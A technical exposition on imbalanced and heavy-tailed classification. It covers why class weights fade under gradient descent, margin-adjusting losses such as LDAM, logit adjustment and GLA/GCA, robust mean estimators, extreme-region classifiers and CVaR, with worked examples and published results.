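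In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that, for linear scores and losses with an exponential tail, the parameters grow like ŵ·ln t. Here t is the number of gradient descent steps, and ŵ is the shortest parameter vector that gives every training case a margin of at least 1. This is the maximum-margin solution, which a support vector machine also finds when it allows no training errors.

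1. All margins grow without limit, because the loss has no minimum at any finite parameters.
2. Each case contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−m), so the cases with the smallest margins eventually dominate.
3. The direction of the parameters therefore becomes a combination of those cases alone, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin solution.

Class weights multiply the contributions in step 2 by constants, which do not change the limiting direction. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove this for weighted losses by minimising the loss under a bound on the length of the parameter vector and then relaxing the bound. Convergence is slow, however, because the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks like 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t.

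Soudry and colleagues cover only special cases of deep networks, such as training a single layer. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the scores by a power of that constant. They also observed growing margins in networks trained on images. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal account of how the effect of weights fades.

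Growing scores are also a problem for anyone who prefers to move the cut-off after training. In a network that Soudry and colleagues trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the validation error fell from 12.4% after 50 epochs (passes through the data) to 8.9% after 4,000, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The network made fewer mistakes, but when it was wrong it gave higher probabilities to the wrong classes. A threshold of 0.001 on such a network's probabilities may therefore not correspond to a real risk of 0.001.

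### Weighted networks in practice

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 class weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained nine networks with each for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but by the end it had no clear effect.

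The networks also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The first figure is based on majority votes over nine networks, which removes some of the randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

One objection is that cats and dogs rarely look alike, so the right decision hardly depends on the weights. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, so that each label had at least about a 5% chance of appearing on any image. If one class is weighted more than 19 times as heavily as the other, always choosing that class minimizes the expected weighted error for this population. But the networks could still fit the noisy sample, and the weights again had little effect on their decisions.

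The effect of the weights can take longer to fade than ordinary training lasts. Practitioners typically fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four epochs, but the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights can therefore work in a short training run, though their effect then depends on when training stops.

An L2 penalty, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect because it keeps the margins finite. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not restore the effect. A residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but the effect disappeared without the normalisation. Byrd and Lipton could not explain this. They also object that the strength of a penalty should not determine how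 much a rare class counts, since no rule connects the penalty to how serious each kind of error is.

### Rare groups and larger models

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies groups that are rare within a class. In the CelebA photographs of celebrities, few blond people are men, so a network can predict hair colour partly from gender. The researchers weighted each combination of hair colour and gender by the inverse of its frequency and varied the width of the network.

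The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. Wide networks that fitted all the training data had a worst-group error above 60%, even though their average error was lower. The same happened with bird photographs, where the background was a misleading clue. The lowest worst-group error there was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data.

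Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to training, which tends to find solutions that memorise few examples. A large model can use gender to predict most people's hair colour and memorise the few blond men, which gives zero training error but fails on new blond men. A small model cannot memorise them, so giving them more weight makes it use features that work for both groups. In simulations, larger models no longer did worse on the group with the highest error when the groups were equally common.

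Removing common cases worked better than weighting. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. Using equal numbers of common and rare cases greatly reduces the precision of logistic regression, but here it also removes the advantage of relying on the misleading clue.

Weights work much better when training stops before the model fits all the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019) tuned the L2 penalty and stopping time of large pretrained networks. They gave rare groups more weight by sampling each group equally often.

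| Data set | Cases in the smallest training group | Worst-group error, unweighted | Worst-group error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 36.3% | 12.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 52.2% | 16.7% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 1,521 of 206,175 | 33.6% | 35.2% |

Weighting did not help on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasised one rare group at the expense of others. Its successes on the image data also relied on validation data with known groups, which the researchers used to choose when to stop training. If there are only 100 failures, holding some out for validation leaves fewer for training.

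### Shifting or scaling the margin

Several remedies change the margin inside the loss instead of the weight outside it. The vector-scaling loss of Kini and colleagues combines them. For a case with label y and margin m, it is

ω_y·ln(1 + e^(ι_y − Δ_y·m)),

where ω_y is an ordinary class weight, ι_y shifts the margin and Δ_y scales it. When m is large, this is close to ω_y·e^(ι_y)·e^(−Δ_y·m). The shift and the weight merge into a single constant, so both fade in the same way. The scale does not fade, because it changes how quickly the loss falls as the margin grows.

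Scott's slope condition shows which threshold each version targets over the whole population. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), it is the η that solves

η·ω₊Δ₊σ(ι₊) = (1 − η)·ω₋Δ₋σ(ι₋).

**Class-dependent margins.** *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019) introduced LDAM, a loss that uses larger margins for rarer classes. As restated in *LMFLOSS* (2022), the margin for class j is C/n_j^(1/4), where n_j is the number of training cases in the class and C is a constant. With 100 failures and 999,900 non-failures, the margin is about ten times as large for failures.

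The LDAM paper justifies this choice with a generalisation bound that gives all classes equal importance. However, both shifts are positive, so both values of σ lie between 1/2 and 1, and the threshold stays above 1/3 for every C. Used alone, LDAM is therefore not consistent for the balanced error when the base rate is below 1/3. The paper also proposes adding class weights only later in training, and says it is not fully clear why this works.

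Aditya Menon and co-authors proposed the logit adjustment loss in 2021. It adds τ·ln p(y) to the score of each class y before computing the cross-entropy, where p(y) is the share of that class in the population. The ideal score without the added term is then ln p(y|x) − τ·ln p(y), plus a constant shared by all classes. At τ = 1, the class with the highest score is the one with the highest ratio p(y|x)/p(y), and choosing it minimises the balanced error.

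*Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves that no other value of τ is consistent for the balanced error. Other values can suit other weightings of the errors. In the monitoring example, τ = 0.75 gives a threshold of 0.001, which is right if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

**Multiplicative scaling** multiplies the score in the loss by a factor Δ that depends on the class. A smaller Δ for the rare class makes its loss fall more slowly as its margin grows, so training gives that class a larger margin. Kini and colleagues prove that on separable data with linear scores, the ratio of the rare class's smallest margin to the common class's approaches Δ₋/Δ₊, where + marks the rare class. In a simulation with 100 cases and up to 300 features, scaling gave a lower balanced error than additive shifts once the model could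 separate the classes.

Scaling can hurt the rare class early in training. In the two-case example, with Δ = 1/2 for the failure, Δ = 1 for the non-failure and no weights, the boundary is at +0.15 at time 1, too close to the failure. It reaches zero at time 4 and eventually settles at −1/3. Kini and colleagues show that when all scores are zero, the gradients equal those of a weighted loss with weights Δ, which gives the rare class less weight. They recommend adding shifts to counter this.

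The threshold over the whole population also moves in the wrong direction, to 2/3 in the example. One possible correction, based on Scott's condition, is to divide each class's cost weight by its Δ. The loss is then calibrated for the right threshold, and the scaling still has an effect once the model has fitted all the data. But a ratio of margins is a ratio of distances, and there is no general formula for choosing it from the cost of missing a failure.

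**Polynomial tails.** Weights can also keep their effect if the loss falls more slowly than an exponential. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines which tails lead to the maximum-margin solution, and Soudry and colleagues report that polynomial tails do not. In 2022, Ke Alexander Wang and co-authors proposed losses with polynomial tails to make weights effective.

This works because the weight scales the margin instead of shifting it. If the loss is close to 1/m for a large margin m, a weight of w makes it close to w/m, which equals 1/(m/w). In the two-case example, a weight of 1,000 makes the ratio of the failure's margin to the non-failure's tend to ten, the cube root of the weight. The boundary therefore tends to −0.82 instead of zero. If the loss is also calibrated for equal costs, cost weights still give the intended threshold.

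| Method | Threshold over the population | Does it still act on separable data? |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights, exponential tail | set by the weights | no |
| LDAM alone | above 1/3 | no |
| Logit adjustment, τ = 1 | base rate p | no |
| Scaling alone, in favour of the rare class | above 1/2 | yes |
| Scaling, with weights divided by Δ | set by the costs | yes |
| Class weights, polynomial tail | set by the weights | yes |

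### GLA and GCA losses

Cortes and colleagues extend logit adjustment and class weighting to the family of losses that ranges from cross-entropy to mean absolute error. If t is the forecast probability of the true class, the loss is −ln t when a parameter q is 0 and (1 − t^q)/q when q is above 0.

The generalised logit-adjusted (GLA) loss adds ln p(y)/(1 − q) to each score before computing t. The generalised class-aware (GCA) loss multiplies the loss by 1/p(y) and divides all scores by a number ρ_y that depends on the true class. At q = 0, GLA is logit adjustment with τ = 1, and GCA is class-weighted cross-entropy if every ρ_y equals 1.

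Cortes and colleagues prove that GLA is consistent for the balanced error when 0 ≤ q < 1. Their H-consistency bound for GLA requires a complete hypothesis class, and they give an example with linear models of limited size in which logit adjustment does not select the best rule. The GCA bounds cover both complete classes and classes with limited scores. All these bounds include minimisability gaps, so they do not rule out failures like the reversal example.

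When q = 0 and both gaps are zero, an excess surrogate risk of ε limits the excess balanced loss to at most √(2ε)/p_min for GLA and √(2ε/p_min) for GCA, where p_min is the share of the rarest class. The balanced loss is the sum of the classes' error rates, so with two classes it is twice the balanced error. With two classes and p_min = 0.0001, these bounds guarantee a balanced error within 5 percentage points of the best only if ε is at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for GLA and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for GCA.

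This comparison makes GCA look better than it is, because its weights also make the surrogate risk much larger. A two-class model that gives every input equal scores has a GLA risk of about 0.001 and a GCA risk of about 1.39. Relative to those risks, the GCA requirement is about seven times less strict, not 10,000 times. Neither level of precision is realistic with 100 failures.

The proofs for GCA also set every ρ_y to 1, although the loss needs different values to have an effect after the model has fitted all the data. Cortes and colleagues recommend values near the cube root of the number of cases in each class. This rule comes from IMMAX, a method that Cortes, Mao, Mohri and Zhong published in 2025 for minimising the ordinary error rate on imbalanced data. They proved that IMMAX is consistent with that target.

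In the two-class case, dividing by ρ_y is the same as setting Δ_y = 1/ρ_y, so the cube-root rule gives the common class the larger margin on separable data. Kini and colleagues recommend the opposite. But over the whole population, the rule favours the rare class too much. In the monitoring example, Scott's condition gives a threshold of about 0.000005 instead of the base rate of 0.0001, so the ideal GCA classifier would flag every input. With these values, GCA is therefore not consistent for the balanced error.

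### Results on unbalanced images

Cortes and colleagues compared the losses on image data sets from which they had removed images to make some classes rare. They trained a 32-layer residual network for 200 epochs with an L2 penalty, and repeated each setting five times. The table gives the balanced error when class sizes fall exponentially from the most common class to the rarest.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, largest class 100 times the smallest | CIFAR-100, 100 times | CIFAR-10, 1,000 times |
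|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2% | 61.5% | 24.6% |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 28.0% | 62.2% | 25.2% |
| LDAM | 26.6% | 60.4% | 23.9% |
| Logit adjustment, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 56.2% | 21.8% |
| GCA | 21.9% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| GLA | 20.7% | 53.7% | 20.4% |

Class weighting was slightly worse than no weighting in all three columns, while logit adjustment reduced the error by 3 to 5 percentage points. The theory for separable data does not explain this difference, since both effects should fade in the limit it describes. The penalty and the limited training time probably keep these networks away from that limit. At small margins, a weight can multiply a rare case's gradient many times, while the shift used in logit adjustment never raises it above the logistic loss's usual maximum.

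The researchers who proposed GLA and GCA ran these comparisons, which provide the weakest evidence for the rarest classes. They removed the same proportion of each class from the test sets as from the training sets. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so at an imbalance ratio of 1,000 the rarest class has about one left, and that image can change the balanced error by 10 percentage points. GCA's lead over GLA at this ratio is 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

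CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so at an imbalance ratio of 1,000 its rarest classes probably have no test images. This would explain why the summed error of plain cross-entropy falls from 61.5 at a ratio of 100 to 38.5 at 1,000, even though the training data are more unbalanced. The claim that GCA does better under extreme imbalance is based partly on tests that probably leave out the rarest classes.

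## What happens when inputs or costs are heavy-tailed?

The bounds on estimation error assumed that the loss on a single case has a known maximum. Heavy tails break this assumption in two ways. Extreme inputs can make the surrogate loss on one case very large, even though a wrong decision still counts as only one error. Extreme costs make the target itself heavy-tailed, because a few failures account for much of the harm. Giving extreme cases less influence can be sensible when only the inputs are extreme, but it can hide the largest losses when the costs are extreme.

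Here, a quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls like t^(−a) as t grows. The exponent a is called the *tail index*, and extreme values are more common when it is smaller. The variance is infinite when a is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when a is 1 or less.

### Extreme inputs

Suppose the score is a linear function of inputs with tail index a, and the classifier misclassifies a fixed share of even the most extreme inputs. The loss on the misclassified inputs then grows with their size, at a rate that depends on the surrogate.

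| Loss | Finite mean if | Finite variance if |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1, sigmoid | always | always |
| Hinge, logistic | a > 1 | a > 2 |
| Squared | a > 2 | a > 4 |
| Exponential | never | never |

Lecué, Lerasle and Mathieu (2018) point out in *Robust classification via MOM minimization* that the 0-1 loss stays bounded whatever the inputs are, so minimising the number of errors is fairly insensitive to heavy tails. The sensitivity comes from replacing the 0-1 loss with a convex surrogate. Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2014) write in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* that essentially all of the theory of empirical risk minimisation assumes losses that are bounded or have tails about as light as those of a normal distribution.

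Suppose a classifier has one feature x and score wx, and the label agrees with the sign of x on 99% of cases, whatever the size of x. Any positive w is then wrong on only 1% of cases. On a sample, the average loss has slope φ′(0)·(1/n)·Σ yᵢxᵢ at w = 0, so a convex calibrated loss gives w the same sign as Σ yᵢxᵢ. If |x| has a finite mean, this sum is almost always positive in a large sample. If |x| has a Pareto distribution (an exact power law above a minimum value) with a = 1/2, a few terms dominate the sum. In about 0.6% of samples, however large, the sum is then negative and the trained classifier is wrong on 99% of cases. A distant group of cases caused the same reversal earlier, but here a single mislabelled case can be enough.

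At a = 1.5, the same accident happens in roughly 1 in 15,000 samples of 1,000 cases. Increasing the sample size 100-fold makes the accident only about ten times rarer. With light-tailed inputs, its probability would fall exponentially as the sample grew.

Extreme inputs can also help. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) studies linear regression with independent heavy-tailed features. The labels follow a linear model with light-tailed noise, so a very large value of one feature allows a precise estimate of that feature's coefficient. With κ cases per feature, the typical prediction error falls like κ^(−1/a), compared with κ^(−1/2) for normally distributed features. At a = 1.5, a hundredfold increase in κ reduces the typical error about 22-fold instead of tenfold. But the probability of an error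 above any fixed large size falls only like 1/κ, because some test inputs are extreme too. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not a full proof, but simulations agree closely with its predictions. The result also requires labels that remain informative at extreme inputs, which the labels in the one-feature example do not.

### A Pareto cost

Suppose the inputs are not heavy-tailed, but the cost of a failure has a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index a. The probability that a failure costs more than x is x^(−a). For a above 1, the mean cost is a/(a − 1), and failures costing more than x account for a share x^(−(a−1)) of the expected cost.

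| Tail index a | Mean | Variance | Typical error of the sample mean | Failures above 10,000 | Their share of the expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | n^(−1/2) | 1 in 10¹² | 0.000001% |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | n^(−1/3) | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1.1 | 11 | infinite | n^(−1/11) | 4 in 100,000 | 40% |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite | does not settle | – | – |

The slow rates come from the largest cost in the sample, which is typically about n^(1/a) among n failures and so moves the average by about n^(1/a − 1). Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many failures at a = 3, 1,000 times as many at a = 1.5 and 100 billion times as many at a = 1.1.

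The monitoring example had 100 failures. If a = 1.1, half of all samples of that size contain no cost above 92. The average cost in those samples is about 4, while the true mean is 11. Failures costing more than 10,000 account for 40% of the expected cost, but a sample of 100 has only a 0.4% chance of including one.

This affects decisions through the cost-sensitive threshold. Suppose the smallest failure cost equals that of 100 false alarms. The true mean is then 1,100 false alarms, and the right threshold is about 0.0009. With an estimated mean of 400, the threshold would be about 0.0025, and the system would raise no alarm at inputs with a risk between the two. Weighting each failure in training by its recorded cost has the same weakness, because the weighted loss is heavy-tailed even if the unweighted loss is bounded. If a is 1 or less, the expected cost of not raising an alarm is infinite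 wherever a failure is possible, so expected cost would justify an alarm at every such input.

### Averages that resist extremes

Some estimators of the mean are less sensitive to extreme values than the ordinary average. One of these, *median-of-means*, divides the sample at random into k groups, averages each group and takes the median of the k averages. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) explain why this works in their survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*.

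1. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group average is within 2σ√(k/n) of the true mean with a probability of at least 3/4.
2. The median can be further away than this only if at least half of the group averages are.
3. The groups are independent, so this happens with a probability of at most e^(−k/8).

With k = 8 ln(1/δ) groups, the error is therefore at most σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

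Olivier Catoni's estimator smoothly reduces the influence of extreme values. The ordinary average is the number y at which the deviations Xᵢ − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator is the y at which the values ψ(λ(Xᵢ − y)) add up to zero, where ψ(u) = ln(1 + u + u²/2) for positive u and −ln(1 − u + u²/2) for negative u. The constant λ sets which deviations count as large. At λ = 0.01, a deviation of 1 still counts as almost exactly 1, while one of 10,000 counts as about 850.

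The next table compares the guarantees for large samples when the variance is finite. The error stays below each entry times σ/√n with the stated probability.

| Probability | Ordinary average | Median-of-means | Catoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 32 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000 | 21 | 5.4 |

The guarantee for the ordinary average depends on 1/√δ, and Catoni constructed distributions for which this is nearly exact. The guarantees for median-of-means and Catoni's estimator depend on √(ln(1/δ)), which grows far more slowly as δ shrinks. But median-of-means has a better guarantee than the ordinary average only when δ is below about 0.6%, and Catoni's estimator needs an upper bound on the variance. Both also need δ in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson show that, when we know only that the variance is finite, no single estimator can achieve this kind of guarantee at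 very different confidence levels at once.

Median-of-means still works with an infinite variance if the distribution has a finite moment of order 1 + r, for some r between 0 and 1. Its error is then of order

(ln(1/δ)/n)^(r/(1+r)).

A Pareto cost with a = 1.5 has finite moments of every order below 1.5, so the exponent of n approaches −1/3, the same as for the ordinary average. Robust estimators make very large errors much less likely but do not make the typical error shrink faster.

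No other estimator can achieve a better rate if we assume only the moment condition. The proof compares two populations in which almost every value is zero. The rare nonzero value is a large +c in one and −c in the other, so their means differ. A sample that misses the rare value is all zeros under either population, so any estimate from it is wrong for at least one of them. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) corrects a constant in the original proof without changing the rate. *Optimal Mean Estimation without a Variance* (2020) gives a matching lower bound in many dimensions.

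### Training with robust averages

Brownlees and colleagues apply Catoni's estimator to training. For every function in the class, they replace the average loss on the sample with Catoni's estimate of the mean loss, then choose the function with the lowest estimate. With N functions whose losses all have a variance of at most v, every estimate is within about √(2v·ln(N/δ)/n) of the true risk with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The chosen function's risk then exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most twice that amount. For example, with 1,000 functions, 10,000 cases and v = 1, the excess is at most about 0.092 with 95% probability.

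For infinite classes, two theorems give bounds of order 1/√n under suitable conditions on the class. The first requires that the losses of any two functions differ by a limited amount at every input, which fails for linear scores with unbounded inputs under the hinge or logistic loss. The second avoids this requirement by measuring distances between functions on the sample. Both need a known bound v that holds for the whole class. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) develops a similar theory for losses whose variance does not exist.

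Hsu and Sabato (2013), in *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, take the median over trained models instead of over losses. They split the data into k groups and train one model on each. Around each model they draw the smallest ball that contains more than half of the models, and select the model with the smallest ball. If each model is within ε of the best one with probability at least 2/3, the selected model is within 3ε with probability at least 1 − e^(−k/18).

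For least squares with d features and n training cases, Hsu and Sabato's method brings the expected loss within a factor of 1 + O(d·ln(1/δ)/n) of the lowest possible, with probability 1 − δ. The labels can be heavy-tailed as long as the lowest possible expected squared loss is finite, but the inputs need finite moments of an order slightly above 4. Their general theorem requires a smooth loss whose sample average is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount. The hinge loss is not smooth, and the logistic loss flattens out at large margins. The general bound also contains a factor of 10,368, so even under the most favourable conditions it takes about 31,000 training cases to guarantee, with 95% probability, a loss at most twice the minimum. Hsu and Sabato acknowledge that such large constants limit the practical gains to settings that demand very high confidence.

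Lecué and colleagues cover the hinge and logistic losses by minimising the median of the average losses in K groups. For linear scores, they need only a limit on the weights and inputs with a finite mean squared length. If no cases are corrupted, the excess surrogate risk within the class is at most

4·max(4·Rad(H), 2θ√(K/n))

with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−K/8), where Rad(H) is the Rademacher complexity and θ limits the root mean square of the scores. For a million cases, weights of length at most 10 and inputs with a mean squared length of 1, 30 groups give a bound of 0.44 with 95% probability, compared with the earlier 0.067 for the logistic loss with inputs of length at most 1.

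The median of several convex functions is generally not convex, so this method loses the main computational advantage of a convex surrogate. Lecué and colleagues found that their algorithm tended to get stuck in local minima when the groups were fixed, so they draw new groups at random before each step and follow the gradient of the loss on the median group.

### When the extremes are real losses

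In their toy example, Lecué and colleagues place one class around (−1, −1) and the other around (1, 1), then add a cluster of points near (24, 8) labeled as the first class. This cluster makes ordinary logistic regression fit a poor boundary, but the robust version ignores it. The cluster is meant to represent human or machine errors, so ignoring it is right. If those points were genuine failures, the robust classifier would have learned to miss them.

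Heavy-tailed costs raise the same difficulty even without a decision boundary. Suppose we use 10,000 failures to estimate the mean of a Pareto cost with a = 1.1, whose true mean is 11. The ordinary average is typically about 7. Median-of-means with 30 groups typically gives about 5.5, because most groups contain none of the largest costs. The median-of-means estimate is more stable but further from the true mean. Capping every cost at 10,000 would also bias the estimate, because the capped cost has a mean of 7.0.

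Defenders of robust methods can reply that every estimator trades bias against variance, and that the trade is safe under a stated moment condition. Brownlees and colleagues prove that the bias from Catoni's function is at most λv. With the usual choice of λ, this bound is √(2v·ln(1/δ)/n), which shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error. Lugosi and Mendelson give a similar bound for a version of the trimmed mean that replaces extreme values with a cut-off. When the variance is finite, the bias from discounting extremes is therefore no larger, up to a constant, than the sampling error that no estimator can avoid. For a Pareto cost with a = 3, 100 failures and δ = 0.05, the bias is at most 0.21, while the mean is 1.5.

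The reply works at a = 3 but gives little protection at a = 1.1, where no finite v exists and the guaranteed error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/11). A sample of 100 failures is also too small to settle which case applies. If we assume an exact Pareto distribution and estimate a from all 100 costs, an estimate of 1.1 has a standard error of about 0.11, so it is compatible with both a = 1.21, where the mean is 5.8, and a = 0.99, where the mean is infinite. Knowledge from outside the sample can help more than a better estimator. For example, if a contract limits liability to 10,000, the capped mean of 7.0 is the correct one.

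Users may also care more about the worst outcomes than about the mean. One measure of these is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases. Trimmed means and median-of-means do not directly address such measures, and *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) describes guarantees for conditional value at risk under heavy tails as largely an open problem.

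### Classification in extreme regions

When extreme inputs have genuine labels, an alternative is to train a separate classifier for the extreme region, as Jalalzai, Clémençon and Sabourin (2018) propose in *On Binary Classification in Extreme Regions*. Ordinary training neglects such regions because they contribute so little to the average. If one input in 1,000 is extreme, a classifier that is wrong on all of them has an error rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than one that is right on all of them. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) describes the same problem in predicting quantiles.

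Jalalzai and colleagues instead target the error rate among inputs whose norm (overall size) exceeds a high threshold t. The method has four steps when it includes the standardisation that later work uses.

1. Put the features on a common scale. A value that only one case in 1,000 exceeds becomes 1,000, whatever the original units. In practice, the ranks in the sample determine the scale.
2. Keep the k cases with the largest norms.
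3. Divide each of these inputs by its norm, which leaves only its direction.
4. Train a classifier on the k directions and use it for all inputs with a large norm, including those larger than any in the sample.

For example, suppose a machine has two sensors. A sensor fault produces a huge reading on one, while a real failure produces huge readings on both. The direction of the vector of readings then distinguishes faults from failures, and its exact size adds no information.

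Discarding the norm is justified if the inputs of each class are *regularly varying*. On the common scale, this means that multiplying a far-out region by ten divides its probability by ten, in the limit of large norms. The norm r and the direction θ then become independent within each class, with a joint density proportional to g₊(θ)/r² for positive cases and g₋(θ)/r² for negative ones. Let p∞ be the share of positives among extreme inputs. In the ratio that gives the probability of a positive label, r² cancels:

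η∞(θ) = p∞·g₊(θ) / [p∞·g₊(θ) + (1 − p∞)·g₋(θ)].

In the limit, the Bayes classifier therefore depends only on the direction. The ideal score for any margin-based surrogate depends only on η, so in the limit it also depends only on the direction. *Cross-validation on Extreme Regions* (2022) extends the result from the 0-1 loss to a wider class of losses. If the two classes had different tail indices, the terms in r would not cancel, and the class with the heavier tail would account for almost all extreme inputs as r grows.

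The theorem also requires η(x) to approach η∞(θ) uniformly as the norm grows. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, explains that the limiting classifier's error rate in the extreme region then comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. This permits extrapolation beyond the data. But no sample can confirm the condition at norms larger than those it contains, and a sensor that saturates at high readings would violate it.

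According to the survey *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* by Clémençon and Sabourin (2025), the error bounds for such methods typically shrink like 1/√k, where k is the number of extreme cases kept. As in the bounds that count failures, the number of relevant cases replaces the total, n. Keeping the most extreme 1,000 of a million cases gives a bound of about 0.03, ignoring constants. A larger k makes the classifier more stable but includes less extreme cases, for which the limit is a poorer approximation. Clémençon and Sabourin note that the bounds often leave out the bias from this approximation, so 0.03 covers only part of the error.

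Jalalzai and colleagues illustrate their approach with numerical experiments, and later work has extended it. *Heavy-tailed Representations, Text Polarity Classification & Data Augmentation* (2020) learns a regularly varying representation of text, since the original features need not be regularly varying. *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications* (2021) analyses classification with standardised inputs, and *On Regression in Extreme Regions* (2023) covers predicting bounded numerical outcomes. Clémençon and Sabourin add a version of the lasso for problems with many features.

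The original method minimises the error rate within the extreme region, so if failures are rare there too, the user still has to add cost weights. The method also doesn't help when ordinary inputs lead to catastrophic costs, because it selects cases by the size of the input, not the size of the loss.

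## Can training target the worst cases instead of the average?

Training only on the extreme region still minimises an average, but over fewer cases. Two other approaches change the criterion. Conditional value at risk averages the loss over the worst few per cent of cases, and adversarial training assumes an attacker makes the worst possible small change to every input. With the 0-1 loss, however, conditional value at risk ranks classifiers almost exactly as the error rate does. For the adversarial version of the 0-1 loss, no convex surrogate is consistent for every population.

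### The worst fraction of cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level q is the mean loss over the worst fraction q of cases. At q = 1 it is the ordinary risk, and as q shrinks toward 0 it approaches the largest loss.

The 0-1 loss takes only two values, which makes its CVaR easy to work out. If the error rate R is below q, the worst fraction contains all the errors and some right decisions, so the mean loss there is R/q. If R is q or more, the worst fraction contains only errors, and the mean loss is 1. Hence

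CVaR = min(1, R/q).

A classifier's CVaR here is its error rate on the fraction q of examples where it does worst. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai et al., 2021) proves that if some classifier has an overall error rate below q, the classifiers with the lowest CVaR are exactly those with the lowest overall error rate. If none does, every classifier has a CVaR of 1.

The table applies the formula to the monitoring example, where 100 of a million inputs lead to a failure.

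| Rule | Error rate | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% | CVaR, worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Flag the 1,000 risky inputs | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flag everything | 0.9999 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 1% and 0.1%, CVaR favours the rule that misses every failure. At 0.01% it cannot tell the three rules apart.

Adding costs changes the ranking, though not necessarily for the better. Suppose again that a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms. Over the worst 0.1% of cases, the mean cost is 100 for never raising an alarm, 51 for flagging the risky inputs and 1 for flagging everything. Flagging everything has the lowest CVaR of the three for every q below about 5%, even though its total cost is almost 20 times that of flagging only the risky inputs. This happens because further false alarms do not raise the CVaR once the worst fraction consists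 entirely of false alarms. With heavy-tailed costs, CVaR is also hard to estimate, because it depends mostly on the few largest costs.

CVaR is one of a family of *distributionally robust risks*, each defined as the highest risk over all populations close to the real one. For CVaR, a population is close if no case has more than 1/q times its real weight. Other versions limit a divergence between the two populations, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hu and co-authors prove a related result for such risks in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016).

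With the 0-1 loss, the adversary can raise the loss only by shifting weight from right decisions to wrong ones. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on R and the limit on the shift. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be at most 0.1, an error rate of 1% becomes about 8% and one of 2% becomes about 11%, so the better classifier is still better in the worst case.

Randomised classifiers are an exception to the formula. Zhai and co-authors prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same error rate, and it can have a lower one. Suppose three classifiers each get a different one of ten cases wrong. Each has a CVaR of 1 over the worst 10%. If we pick one of the three at random for every decision, three cases each have a 1/3 chance of a wrong decision, so the CVaR falls to 1/3. Randomising spreads the risk more evenly over the cases,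 which may matter for fairness, but the expected number of errors stays the same.

### The worst fraction with a surrogate loss

A surrogate loss distinguishes slightly wrong decisions from badly wrong ones, so its CVaR could lead to a different classifier. A short argument shows that this does not happen if the learner can use any function. By a standard formula, the CVaR of a surrogate φ is the lowest value, over all numbers t, of

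t + (1/q) × the average of max(0, φ − t).

Suppose φ is convex and calibrated.

1. For a fixed t, minimising the CVaR means minimising the average of a truncated loss, max(0, φ − t), which is also convex.
2. A score of zero everywhere has a CVaR of φ(0). Values of t above φ(0) give something larger, so we can ignore them.
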